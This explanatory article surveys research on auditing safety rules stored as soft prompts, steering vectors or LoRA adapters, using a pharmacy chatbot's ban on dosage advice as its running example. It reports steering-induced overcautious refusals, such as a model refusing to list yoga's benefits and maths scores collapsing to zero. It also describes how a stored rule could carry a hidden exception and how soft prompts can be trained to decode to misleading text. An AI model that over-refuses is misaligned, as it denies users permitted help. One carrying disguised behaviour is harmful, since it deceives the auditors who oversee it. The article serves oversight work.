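# Auditing safety rules stored as soft prompts, steering vectors or LoRA weights

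## How a safety rule comes to be stored as numbers

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a company that offers one to the public usually wants it to refuse some requests. The company can write the rule for what to refuse as a sentence. For example, a pharmacy chain might start every conversation with the hidden instruction "Do not tell customers how much of a medicine to take." Anyone with access to that sentence can read it, dispute it and compare it with the law.

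Developers can also give a model the same ban without writing it down. They gather example requests, decide which ones the model should refuse, and use the examples to derive a set of numbers that makes it refuse them. The result is a vector-encoded rule, a behavioural constraint held only as learned numbers, with no text that defines it. Such rules come as soft prompts, steering vectors or LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters. In each case the underlying base model keeps its original weights, and the rule is stored in a separate file. Whoever has to vouch for the pharmacy's chatbot, perhaps a regulator or an internal safety team, opens that file and finds anywhere from a few thousand to several million decimal numbers.

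### Tokens, embeddings, layers and activations

A model begins by cutting its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it looks up a list of numbers, the token's embedding. In Llama 3.1 8B, an openly published model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the same model, and every layer adds something to every list. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, describe a layer as two additions:

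x ← x + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ), then x ← x + MLP(x)

Here x is the list for the token at position i. The attention term, Attn, brings in information from that token and the ones before it. The MLP term is the output of a small network that works on one position at a time. An activation is the list for a given token at a given layer. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

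An activation of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so it can be moved in a direction. To change a model's behaviour, a developer can move activations in this way between layers, put extra embeddings in front of the input, or change the weights, which are the stored numbers the layers compute with.

### Soft prompts

A soft prompt is a sequence of trained vectors placed before the user's input. The model receives [p₁ … pₙ; x], where p₁ to pₙ are the trained vectors and x is the embeddings of the input. Each trained vector has the same length as an ordinary embedding but need not match the embedding of any real word. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, proposed learning these vectors by backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how a small change in each adjustable number would alter the error.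 Training then adjusts each number to reduce the error. It changes only the soft prompt and leaves the model fixed, so one copy of the model can serve many tasks with a different soft prompt for each.

For the pharmacy, a training example might pair the question "How much ibuprofen can my four-year-old have?" with a reply that declines and points to the pharmacist. Training adjusts the vectors P to minimise −Σ log p(y | [P; x]; θ), where x is the question, y the wanted reply and θ the frozen weights. This makes the wanted replies as probable as possible. The developer chooses how many vectors to use. The trained vectors are tied to one base model because they act only through its layers.

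Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, show how small such a rule can be. Their "policy patch" for Llama 2 7B has 50 vectors of 4,096 numbers, about 0.2 million parameters, or 0.003% of the model. They trained separate patches to reduce toxicity, reduce gender bias and refuse harmful requests. They first trained each patch to reproduce the answers of a safer reference model, then trained it on pairs of answers in which the reference model's was labelled better than the unpatched model's. The patch cut toxicity by 69%, while a LoRA adapter with 40 million parameters cut it by 73%. In the refusal test, the patched models complied with roughly as few harmful requests as the reference model did.

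Arif and colleagues got better results when they started training from the embeddings of a written instruction, such as "Generate a safe response", than from random numbers. On toxicity, the share of safe outputs was 0.82 against 0.34. Training then changed the numbers, so an auditor can treat the starting sentence as a clue to the rule but not as its definition. The team also tried combining a toxicity patch with a bias patch by averaging them, which did not keep both rules in force the way listing two written bans on a page would. The toxic rate went back to 100%, the same as with no patch. The measure of gendered language, which the bias patch alone had reduced to 0.01, rose to 0.60, close to the unpatched 0.66.

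A case built for phones comes from Qualcomm. Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, start from a common arrangement in which a second model, the guard, checks each answer and substitutes a fixed refusal when it classes the answer as unsafe. With Llama Guard 3-1B as the guard, the share of safe responses from a small Llama model rose from 71% to 99%. But the pair needed twice the memory, and 4.6 billion operations per token where the model alone needed 2.1 billion. The method, TV-DiSP, trains 100 soft-prompt vectors so that one model imitates the pair:

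- where the guard would pass the draft answer, the model should produce that answer unchanged;
- where the guard would block it, the model should produce the refusal.

The vectors added under 1% to memory use and under 10% to computation. On the Gemma and Llama models of two to three billion parameters, they improved safety by 20% on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. But on a Snapdragon phone, accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 52.5% to 48.5%, and the share of prompts whose instructions the model followed in full fell from 58.4% to 53.5%.

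The training data were 10,000 unlabelled prompts, so the system learned what to forbid only from the guard's verdicts. TV-DiSP has a mathematical guarantee that, for any score between −1 and 1, the average score of the distilled model differs from that of the guarded pair by at most twice the total variation distance between their outputs (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). This gives the pharmacy limited assurance, because training reduces that distance on average over the training prompts, and nobody has measured it on questions about ibuprofen. The judge in the safety tests was Llama Guard 3-8B, a larger model from the same family as the teacher, so a blind spot common to both would not have shown up in the scores.

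### Steering vectors and the refusal direction

A steering vector is a fixed vector that the developer adds to the activations at a chosen layer while the model runs. The new activation is h′ = h + αv, where h is the original activation, v is the steering vector and α is the strength. All the model's weights stay frozen. Developers often compute v by subtracting one average activation from another, without training it in the usual sense.

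Arditi and colleagues used that method to find what is now called the refusal direction, a direction in activation space along which a model becomes more likely to refuse. They ran a chat model on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and took the difference. They repeated this at every layer and at several token positions, then kept the vector that worked best on a separate set of prompts. Adding the vector made models refuse ordinary requests. Google's Gemma 7B normally lists three benefits of yoga when asked, but with the vector added it refused, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

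The vector is only part of such a rule. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, scaled their refusal directions to a standard length and still needed a different layer and strength (α) for each model: layer 20 with α = 100 for Gemma 2 9B, layer 16 with α = 2.5 for Llama 3 8B, and layer 14 with α = 15 for Qwen 7B. An overseer who receives v without the layer, the strength and the name of the base model can't tell what it does.

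The same study is relevant to the dosage ban because one of its eleven categories of refusal is unqualified professional advice. The eleven directions are geometrically distinct, with typical cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle) and some pairs close to perpendicular. Steering along the advice direction nevertheless increased refusals of harmless prompts as well as those that deserved refusal. At the reported strengths, Gemma and Llama refused all 100 prompts of each kind, so a pharmacy chatbot steered this way would refuse even to give the opening hours. At weaker settings, the two refusal rates still rose together. The choice of direction affected how the models refused, with some directions producing professional disclaimers and others talk of illegality or harm. The pattern held in all three models tested, though they were small, at seven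 to nine billion parameters.

In reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, refusal depends on both the activations and the written reasoning, so examining a vector alone gives an incomplete account of the rule. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tests steering when the written reasoning is held fixed, removed, or regenerated under steering. Holding the reasoning fixed partly counteracted the effect of steering the activations.

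To make a steering vector selective, a developer needs a switch. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built one of the early versions, known as CAST. It uses a second vector c, the condition vector, which they extract from prompts on a given topic:

h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · α · v

The similarity term measures how closely the activation lines up with c. The function f returns 1 if the similarity falls on the chosen side of a threshold θ and 0 otherwise, so the refusal vector v acts only on prompts that meet the condition. The check happens once, when the model first reads the prompt. If the prompt meets the condition, v stays on for the whole reply.

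Lee and colleagues tested the switch on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table gives the percentage refused in each group, harmful first, for four of their seven models.

| Model | No vector | Refusal vector alone | With the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 96.4 | 90.7 / 2.2 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 / 0.6 | 77.1 / 46.0 | 69.8 / 1.8 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 / 0.2 | 99.3 / 94.8 | 88.2 / 6.8 |
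| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 / 1.0 | 98.0 / 91.8 | 83.3 / 2.4 |

The condition removed nearly all the needless refusals and gave back some of the wanted ones.

The same work includes a narrower condition, "health consultation", which is close to what the pharmacy wants. On Hermes 2 Pro, the check runs at layer 4 and triggers when the similarity exceeds 0.014. The refusal vector then acts at layer 15 and layers 17 to 24 with strength 1.7. To obtain the condition vector, the researchers had another language model rewrite ordinary instructions so that they touched on health, producing examples such as "Write three factors affecting digestive well-being". A vector learned from such examples detects health topics in general, and no one could tell from its numbers that the pharmacy meant only doses.

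A rule's effect depends on the direction of the comparison as much as on the vectors. Changing "greater than" to "less than" applies the rule to exactly the prompts it previously excluded, so a model that refused health questions now refuses everything else. Lee and colleagues present this as a useful way to confine an assistant to a single subject, but the setting is easy to get wrong. In their software, it describes the threshold relative to the similarity, so the value "smaller" makes the rule apply when the similarity is larger than the threshold.

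### LoRA adapters

A LoRA adapter changes the computation inside the layers. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, training produces two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, where r is called the rank. Training updates only A and B and leaves W frozen. The model then uses W + sBA in place of W, where s is a constant scaling factor. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 8 have 65,536 in total. The developer chooses the rank, the scaling factor and which of the model's matrices receive an adapter. The finished adapter fits only the base model it was trained with.

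An ordinary adapter acts on every input, but *CLEAR* (2026) describes a safety adapter with a gate that scales its effect: h′ = (W + g(x)ΔW)h, where ΔW is the scaled product BA and g(x) is a number between 0 and 1. A small network computes g(x) from the base model's activations on the prompt before the reply begins, and the value stays fixed throughout the reply. The gate was trained on about 262,000 prompts labeled safe or unsafe. The adapter was trained only on the unsafe prompts, each paired with a response that refuses or redirects. On Llama 3 8B, the method trains 5.51 million parameters, with 3.41 million in the adapter and the rest in the gate.

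On that model, the share of HarmBench attacks that succeeded fell from 32.25% to 0.50%. Wrongful refusals, measured on safe prompts that sound dangerous, rose from 2.8% to 4.8%. An adapter without the gate stopped every attack but lowered maths accuracy from 75.1% to 66.7%, while the gated version kept it at 73.5%. The trade-off looked worse on Gemma 2 2B, where wrongful refusals doubled from 4.8% to 9.6%.

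An overseer has to examine the gate as well as A and B, which alone reveal little about where the rule applies. The adapter never trained on safe prompts, so its good behaviour on them depends on the gate staying low. The gate is also continuous. A prompt that scores 0.4 receives 40% of the correction, which may not be enough to produce a refusal. As *CLEAR* acknowledges, an unsafe prompt with a low score can bypass the adapter entirely. A polite question about ibuprofen could plausibly do this because it looks nothing like the jailbreak attempts in the training data, so the pharmacy would have to label its own prompts.

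### Why developers choose these forms

The obvious reason to store a safety rule as numbers is that retraining a large model takes computing power, curated data and a long round of validation. Arif and colleagues note that vendors typically release major versions once or twice a year. A safety fault found between releases needs a quicker fix. The vendor can send customers a small file, much like a software patch, without handing over the safer model used to train it. Steering is even quicker. Lee and colleagues could reproduce most of their experiments within an hour, and spent most of that time searching for the threshold and the layer.

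The choice among soft prompts, steering vectors and LoRA weights depends on the job. When Alfarra and colleagues put their guard model's behaviour into each form, soft prompts outperformed LoRA adapters with the same number of parameters, in some cases by more than 20%. Steering vectors made a one-billion-parameter model slightly safer and a three-billion-parameter model less safe. They attribute this to a single vector having too little capacity to hold the guard's judgments. The models were small and compressed for phones, so the ranking may not hold in a data centre, where a larger adapter is easy to run.

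Developers could instead write the rule down, and the evidence that learned numbers work better than words is weaker than it looks. Arif and colleagues found that their patches gave large gains and a written instruction only modest ones, but the instruction on the toxicity task was just three words, "Generate safe responses." Lee and colleagues also beat a baseline that simply told the model which category to answer and which to refuse. Neither group compared learned numbers with a careful page of policy that includes definitions and examples, as a pharmacy's lawyers would write.

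### The forbidden set

With a written rule, people can at least argue about what the words cover. A vector-encoded rule has no words, so its content has to be what it does. The forbidden set is the set of requests that the model refuses when the rule is applied:

F = { x : the base model with the rule refuses x }

The definition covers the whole system, so changing the strength, the threshold or the base model changes F even if the vectors stay the same. It also includes requests that the base model would have refused anyway. Qwen 1.5 1.8B refused 46% of the harmful test prompts without an added vector, so a fair account of a rule separates the refusals it adds from those the base model already made.

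Two auditors could draw different forbidden sets for the same file if they test for refusals differently. Lee and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if a classifier labelled it one or if it contained any of a list of words and phrases, including "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful". A chatbot that gave a full ibuprofen dose and added that more would be harmful would count as having refused. For wrongful refusals, *CLEAR* checks only how a reply begins, so a reply that opens with pleasantries and then declines would count as an answer.

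### What an overseer needs to know

A rule learned from examples may not forbid everything it should, because it covers new wordings only as far as training happened to generalise. Some of the pharmacy's customers will ask about doses without using the word "dose". They will ask whether two spoonfuls are all right for a toddler, or whether they can double up after missing a tablet. Even with CAST, Hermes 2 Pro failed to refuse about one in six harmful prompts of the kind CAST was built to stop.

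A safety rule can pass the usual check for excessive refusal and still forbid more than intended, even disabling an entire subject. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran CAST on three models as a comparison for their own method. With CAST, Llama 3.1 8B still complied with 90% of safe questions phrased to sound dangerous, against 92% without steering. But its scores on two sets of maths problems fell from 45% and 81% to 0%, and the other two models also scored 0% on both. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to the condition mistaking maths for malicious prompts. They were testing a rival method and had to choose its settings, so their configuration may have contributed to the failure.

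A stored rule could contain a hidden exception, a rare input condition that switches the rule off or changes what it does. For example, the chatbot might refuse every dosage question except those that name one manufacturer's painkiller. None of the systems described here is known to contain such an exception, but the formats allow one. Lee and colleagues combined several conditions in one model, adding refusal for some topics and subtracting it for others, and an exception requires only a second condition of that kind. In CAST, the exception would at least appear as an extra vector with its own threshold. In a soft prompt or an ungated adapter, there would be no separate part to find, and a tester who never typed the manufacturer's name would see only correct refusals.

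Comparing the deployed file number by number with the one that was examined shows whether the vectors match, but much of the rule may lie outside them. In CAST, the layers, strength, threshold and direction of the comparison are settings that someone passes to the software at run time. A customer who applies a policy patch locally might average it with another patch or load it onto a newer version of the base model. The pharmacy's auditor therefore has to identify the running combination of base model, learned numbers and settings, and repeat the check whenever any of them changes.

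## Reading a soft prompt through its nearest words

A soft prompt looks like the easiest of the three kinds of vector-encoded rule to turn into a sentence. Its vectors have the same form as word embeddings, so the pharmacy's auditor can find the token whose embedding is closest to each vector and write those tokens out in order. This method, called nearest-word projection, takes seconds and needs only the soft prompt and the base model's embedding table.

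### How the projection works

Let e₁ … e_V be the embeddings of the V tokens in the vocabulary, and let p be one trained vector. We can decode p to the token i with the smallest distance ‖p − eᵢ‖, or to the token with the largest dot product p · eᵢ (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add the results).

Suppose a vocabulary has only two words, "never" with embedding (0, 0) and "always" with embedding (1, 0). A soft prompt vector starts training at "never" and ends at (0.4, 0.3). Its distance from "never" is √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5, and its distance from "always" is √(0.36 + 0.09) ≈ 0.67. The vector still decodes to "never", although it has moved a distance equal to half the gap between the two words. It would also decode to "never" at (0.4, 30), because only the first coordinate determines which word is closer.

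The dot product is 0 for "never" and 0.4 for "always", so by this measure the same vector decodes to "always" instead. The dot product generally favours tokens with long embeddings, so the two measures can also disagree in real, more complex vocabularies. An audit report that quotes a decoded prompt should name the measure used to decode it.

The projection loses information whichever distance measure the auditor picks. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu et al., 2021) gives a short proof. If D is the distance from a word to its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary, every point within D/2 of the word is closer to it than to any other word, so infinitely many points decode to the same word. The region of points that decode to a word is called its cell. The decoded text shows only which cell a vector is in, but the model computes with the vector's exact position.

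The decoded text is often unreadable. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained soft prompts of 100 vectors for the small language model T5-small on yes/no questions about a passage. The decoded prompts were a mix of Romanian words, fragments of code and many repetitions of "yes". A reader might guess the form of the answers from the repeated "yes", but could not have worked out the task. Patel and colleagues also note that using decoded text of this kind as an ordinary prompt loses all the improvement the soft prompt had brought. They suggest that words are so sparse in the embedding space that a trained vector usually ends up far from all of them.

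Gibberish at least warns the auditor that the decoding has failed. A fluent sentence with the wrong meaning gives no such warning.

### Prompts trained to decode to the wrong text

Khashabi and colleagues set out to produce such sentences on purpose. They picked a task and an unrelated text, then trained a soft prompt to perform the task while decoding to the text. Their training objective was

ℓ′(p) = ℓ(p; D) + γ · ‖p − E(t)‖² / L

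The first term is the ordinary error on the task's dataset D. In the second, E(t) stands for the embeddings of the chosen text t, L is the text's length in tokens, and γ sets how strongly training pulls the prompt towards that text. In the experiments, γ = 0.01 worked for every task and text. Training started from the embeddings of t, and the final decoding used the dot product.

The tasks were five standard classification problems, none of which involved safety or refusal. The team used 62 texts: 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 sentences from the Pile, a large collection of training text. Most experiments ran on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. The table compares prompts trained without and with the second term, averaged over all the texts and three runs each. Overlap is a word-level score of how well the decoded prompt matches the chosen text.

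| Task | Accuracy without the pull (%) | Accuracy with it (%) | Overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Type of question | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

Disguising the prompts lowered accuracy by an average of about 1.5% of its original value. One prompt decoded, word for word, to a line of computer code, yet it sorted film reviews into five classes as well as an undisguised prompt did. Khashabi and colleagues then wrote accurate descriptions of each task and trained prompts to decode to those. The loss was again about 1.5%, so prompts that decoded to an accurate description performed no better than prompts that decoded to nonsense. They named this effect prompt waywardness.

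Khashabi and colleagues also found that short texts were hard to imitate. The overlap stayed below 60% with four tokens but was nearly perfect from about 14 tokens upwards, and most written safety instructions are longer than that. The disguise also reduced performance less in larger models. On the two-class film reviews, the loss fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to 0.2% in the largest, with 1.5 billion. That trend comes from a single task and one family of old, small models, but it fits the paper's proposed explanation that a deeper network can turn a slight change at its input into a large change at its output.

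In a few of the published examples, the decoded text differs by a word or two from the text chosen to disguise the task, and the stray word relates to the real task. "Terrible" appears in computer code when the task is judging films, and "Category" appears in an instruction about combining facts when the task is sorting news. An auditor who finds an odd token in an otherwise sensible decoded prompt shouldn't dismiss it as noise.

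Khashabi and colleagues describe a hypothetical misuse of the effect. A company sells a soft prompt that ranks job applicants and shows customers its decoded text, a harmless description of ranking by merit, but the prompt marks down a minority group. Customers who try it on a few applications may not notice if none come from that group. The measured results show only that a determined developer can find prompts with misleading decoded text for simple classification. They do not establish whether ordinary safety training produces anything similar when nobody intends to deceive.

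### Safety prompts that change while their words stay the same

It does, and the clearest evidence comes from a method for improving written safety prompts. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) starts with the official safety prompts for Llama 2 and Mistral and a two-sentence version of the Llama 2 prompt. Its method, DRO (Directed Representation Optimization), converts the words into embeddings and then trains the embeddings.

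The training data are 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in matching form, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge. For each question, DRO takes the activation of the last token at the top layer and reduces it to its four main components. A simple classifier, fitted to how often the model refused, turns those components into a refusal score f. For a harmful question, training then minimises

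−log σ(f(x_θ) − f(x₀))

where x_θ is the activation with the trained prompt, x₀ is the activation with the original words, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the trained prompt raises the refusal score above what the words alone achieve. For harmless questions, the objective rewards a lower score. A second loss helps the model keep telling harmful questions from harmless ones, and a penalty limits changes to the rest of the activation so that ordinary answers don't deteriorate.

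Zheng and colleagues tested the result on eight chat models of about seven billion parameters, using 100 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. On average, the models complied with 10.3% of the requests when given the Llama 2 prompt in its original words, and with 1.4% after DRO. Wrongful refusals of harmless questions also fell, from 7.1% to 2.0%. Most of the drop in compliance came from one weak model, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which went from 62% to 6%. Several of the others already complied with few of the requests before DRO.

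The researchers then decoded all 24 trained prompts, three for each model. Decoding by distance returned the exact text that training had started from for 18 prompts, and text that differed by a few tokens for the other six.

The clearest case is the short prompt on Mistral v0.1, whose second sentence is "Always answer as helpfully as possible, while being safe." With the prompt as plain text, the model complied with 81% of the AdvBench requests. With the trained embeddings it complied with only 11%, even though they decoded to the same words. An overseer who read the decoded text would have seen no change and had no reason to expect so many more refusals. Plug-in evaluation, in which the auditor feeds the decoded text back to the model and compares behaviour, would have revealed the difference.

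The six altered decodings are no better as a guide to the model's behavior. Mistral v0.2 complied with 3% of the AdvBench requests before training and 1% after, yet the decoded prompt changed from "Your answers should not include" to "Your answers should have include". An auditor who relied on the decoded text would have wrongly reported that training had removed the ban on harmful content.

Counting changed words does not measure how far the embeddings have moved either. The average shift per token ranged from 0.38 to 0.90. All six prompts whose text changed had moved by 0.50 or less, whereas Code Llama's three prompts had moved by between 0.69 and 0.90 and still decoded to their original text. Models space their word embeddings differently, so these distances are only roughly comparable between models. For the same reason, a changed word shows only that a vector is now closest to a different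 word, and it may have moved only a short distance to get there.

DRO has no loss term that keeps the embeddings close to their original words. They probably stay close because training starts from those words and takes only 160 small steps. *The Safety Operator* (2026) does add such a term. It trains the embeddings of a safety instruction with a penalty on their squared distance from the original ones. Apart from a constant factor, Khashabi and colleagues used the same penalty to disguise a prompt as irrelevant text, but here the target is the developer's own instruction. A developer might add the penalty to stop the prompt from drifting into regions where the model behaves oddly, but it also makes the decoded text more likely to match the original, whatever the prompt has learned.

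Very small changes to embeddings can be enough to alter a model's behaviour. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) changed the embeddings of the user's own request while the model was running. Their experiment involves no stored rule, but it shows how much behaviour can vary while the nearest words stay the same. Their procedure scores the model's reply with OpenAI's moderation service, which rates text in 13 categories of harm. If the highest score is 0.1 or more, the procedure adds random noise to the request's embeddings eight times, generates a reply each time, and uses the scores to estimate which direction makes the reply less harmful. It takes a step in that direction and tries again, up to ten times.

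The moderation service flagged 218 of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to 2,000 harmful requests written to get around safety training. After the procedure it flagged none, and one step was usually enough. Flagged replies also fell to zero for three other models, and from 278 to 59 for Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model. In every case the altered embeddings decoded to the user's original words. Saglam and Kalogerias say this is because the cells are large. A vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens is sparse in a space of more than a thousand dimensions, so a small step almost never reaches a cell's boundary.

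The danger for the pharmacy is a loosened rule. Suppose a developer starts from the written ban on dosage advice and trains its embeddings on examples that let one manufacturer's painkiller through. The decoded prompt could easily be the original sentence, and the auditor would approve a ban with a hidden exception. Nobody has published this experiment. Saglam and Kalogerias tried reversing their procedure to make replies more harmful, but it failed. They think safety training surrounds ordinary requests with a broad region in which the model keeps refusing. Their result offers only limited reassurance, because the procedure relied on reply scores that were already so low that noise obscured most differences between them. A developer who trains a soft prompt can calculate exact gradients, as Khashabi and colleagues did. Models also readily give ibuprofen doses, so safety training would do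 little to prevent this change.

The nearest neighbours sometimes carry part of what a prompt has learned. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trains one to three vectors to help a vision-language model find objects in photographs. Replacing each trained vector with its nearest text token, or with the nearest fragment of an image, kept most of the improvement. When the request left out the object's name, the nearest image fragments showed the object. But the nearest text tokens stayed close to the blank space where training started, so a reader would learn almost nothing from them even where the substitution worked.

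An auditor can check whether a soft prompt is ordinary text by subtracting from each vector the embedding of its nearest token. If every difference is zero, the decoded words are exactly what the model receives. Otherwise, the words are only an approximation, and the size of the differences doesn't show how they affect the model.

### Training soft prompts to stay readable

A developer could instead be required to produce a prompt that passes the subtraction test. Patel and colleagues distinguish two properties that such a prompt needs. It is faithful if the decoded text captures what the trained vectors do. They propose measuring this by the distance between the vectors and the words, the difference in the model's outputs, or the difference in task performance. The prompt is scrutable if a person can understand the text. As a stand-in for human judgement, they used perplexity, which measures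 how poorly a language model, here GPT-2 XL, predicts a text. Lower perplexity is meant to indicate more natural language.

To get a faithful reading, Patel and colleagues tried PEZ, an existing method from the paper "Hard Prompts Made Easy". PEZ trains a continuous vector. At each step it finds the nearest word embedding, computes the gradient of the error there, and uses that gradient to update the continuous vector. The finished prompt consists of real tokens, so nothing is lost in decoding. On the yes/no questions, PEZ reached 38% accuracy, the same as with no prompt, while the best ordinary soft prompt reached 62%. Patel and colleagues attribute this to training that did not converge. A single failure on a very small model is weak evidence about the method in general.

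They tried to make prompts scrutable with RLPrompt, which trains a small network to write prompts out of real tokens and rewards it when the prompts raise accuracy. They added a reward for low perplexity. DistilGPT2, another very small model, used the prompts to label film reviews as positive or negative.

| Length | Reward | Accuracy | Example of a resulting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | accuracy only | 0.81 | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
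| 5 tokens | accuracy and readability | 0.71 | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
| 5 tokens | readability only | 0.50 | Site Style Set Style : |

With 15 tokens, the readability reward lowered accuracy from 0.78 to 0.69, and the example prompt repeats "Site", "Manager" and "State". Perplexity rewards text that a language model can easily predict, and a repeated word is very easy to predict. The words became more common but had no connection with films or opinions, so an auditor still could not use the prompt. Results were a little better when the task was to rewrite Yelp reviews in another style. The prompts lost about 10% on the score for preserved content, and single words became easier to recognise, but the prompts as a whole still made no sense.

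Later work gets much closer to natural language. In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) search for a question q that would lead a model to a known answer a. They argue that earlier methods produce gibberish because those methods maximise only P(a | q), the probability of the answer given the question, which is high for many strange strings. Their program also uses P(q), the probability of the question as a piece of language. It starts from a plausible question, proposes small edits, and accepts or rejects each one at random in a way that, over time, favours questions with a high product P(a | q) · P(q).

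The test used 371 questions and answers with Llama 3.2 1B. PEZ still gave gibberish with P(q) in its objective. The sampled questions were mostly readable, and the model's confidence in the right answers was only slightly lower than with the real questions. A language model judge picked the sampled question as the most plausible of four candidates in 329 cases.

The recovered prompts were readable and effective, but not always correct. For the answer "Roger Federer", the method produced "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page", when the real question was who holds the most Wimbledon singles titles. Both lead the model to the same name. An auditor would face the same problem with a safety rule. A fluent sentence might reproduce every refusal in the test set and still differ from the stored rule in other cases, for instance by banning all talk of painkillers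 when the stored rule bans only doses. The researchers also searched directly for text, with no trained vectors to decode. Translating an existing soft prompt into a working instruction is harder. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) trained a model to do this, and the model's descriptions kept on average 32% of the original performance when used as prompts.

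## Asking the model to describe a soft prompt

Nearest-word projection examines each vector of a soft prompt separately, before the base model processes it. But the rule takes effect only when the model's layers combine those vectors with one another and with the user's question. An auditor might therefore learn more by having the model process the soft prompt and then asking it for a description in English.

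If the pharmacy's auditor loads the soft prompt and asks the model "What are you forbidden to discuss?", the soft prompt will still influence the reply. A soft prompt trained to sort film reviews may make the model answer "positive" or "negative" to anything, and one trained to make the model refuse may make it refuse this question too. The auditor could avoid this by copying the activations that the soft prompt produces into a different prompt.

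### Moving activations into a second prompt

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, describe a general method for doing this. It needs a source prompt, which contains whatever the auditor wants explained, and a target prompt, which invites an explanation and contains a placeholder such as the letter x. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the source prompt and save the activation h of a chosen token at a chosen layer.
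2. If necessary, apply a transformation f to h, for example to make it fit a different model.
3. Run the model on the target prompt up to a chosen layer.
4. Replace the placeholder's activation at that layer with f(h), run the remaining layers and let the model write.

In one example, the source prompt was "Diana, Princess of Wales" and the target prompt listed a few names with short descriptions, followed by x. The researchers copied the activation of the source's last token to the position of x. When the activation came from the first two layers, the model wrote "Country in the United Kingdom", which describes Wales. At layer 4 it described a title held by queens, and at layer 6 it described Diana, with her dates. The description changed with the layer because the last token gradually took in information from the words before it.

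The method needs no training, and it clearly beat a trained classifier on six of 12 kinds of factual and common-sense question. It named a company's chief executive correctly 48% of the time, compared with 5% for the classifier. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues counted an answer as correct if any choice of target layer produced it, and an auditor who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which layer gives the right one.

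They also point out that the layers after the replacement can add information that the copied activation did not hold. Diana's dates may have come from the model's general knowledge. Similarly, if a soft prompt's activations encoded only the general topic of medicines, the model could fill in a plausible pharmacy policy that nobody had trained into the prompt.

### Reading classification prompts with InSPEcT

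In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) adapted the method to soft prompts and called the result InSPEcT. They run a soft prompt of n vectors through the model and save all n activations at one layer. Their target prompt is a list of task descriptions, such as "Determine who is the author of a given text: Shakespeare or Marlowe", followed by n copies of x. They replace the activations of the x's with the saved ones and let the model continue. If the model has processed the soft prompt as a task, it should add a description of that task in the same format.

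None of their tasks involved safety. They started with the five classification tasks that Khashabi and colleagues had used, but dropped question-type classification because the soft prompts had low accuracy and the descriptions were poor. For each task they trained 12 soft prompts of 7, 14, 28 or 56 vectors, and saved copies during training. They read every copy with three target prompts. The base models were Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

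Ramati and colleagues scored the descriptions in two ways. The class rate is the share of the task's labels that appear in the description. If the task is to label film reviews "positive" or "negative", a description that mentions only "positive" scores 0.5. ROUGE-1 measures how many individual words the description shares with a reference description. They removed common words such as "the" before comparing the words, and used the best match among eight to ten references.

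The best descriptions had a class rate of 1.0 and a ROUGE-1 score between 0.8 and 0.9. One for film reviews read "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". Others were only lists, such as "World, Technology, Business, Sports, and Politics" for the news task. That list has a class rate of 1.0 even though the task has no politics label, because the measure doesn't count extra items. In an audit, inventing a ban would be as serious an error as leaving one out.

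Descriptions generally improved as the soft prompt's accuracy rose, and longer soft prompts were easier to decode. Ramati and colleagues suggest this is because longer prompts need to pack fewer features into each vector. If the link with accuracy held for safety rules, it would help overseers, because rules that worked well enough to deploy would also be among the easier ones to decode.

Missing labels were harder to interpret. The soft prompts for five-class film reviews reached only 50% to 60% accuracy, and their descriptions often listed "good", "bad" and "neutral" but left out "great" and "terrible". Ramati and colleagues suggested that these omissions might explain the low accuracy. Yet the soft prompts whose descriptions named only three labels still classified 55% of the "great" reviews and 43% of the "terrible" ones correctly, so the omissions pointed to a real weakness but didn't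 mean that the soft prompts never used those labels. Similarly, if a decoded pharmacy rule mentions adult doses but not children's doses, the auditor can't assume that the chatbot answers questions about children.

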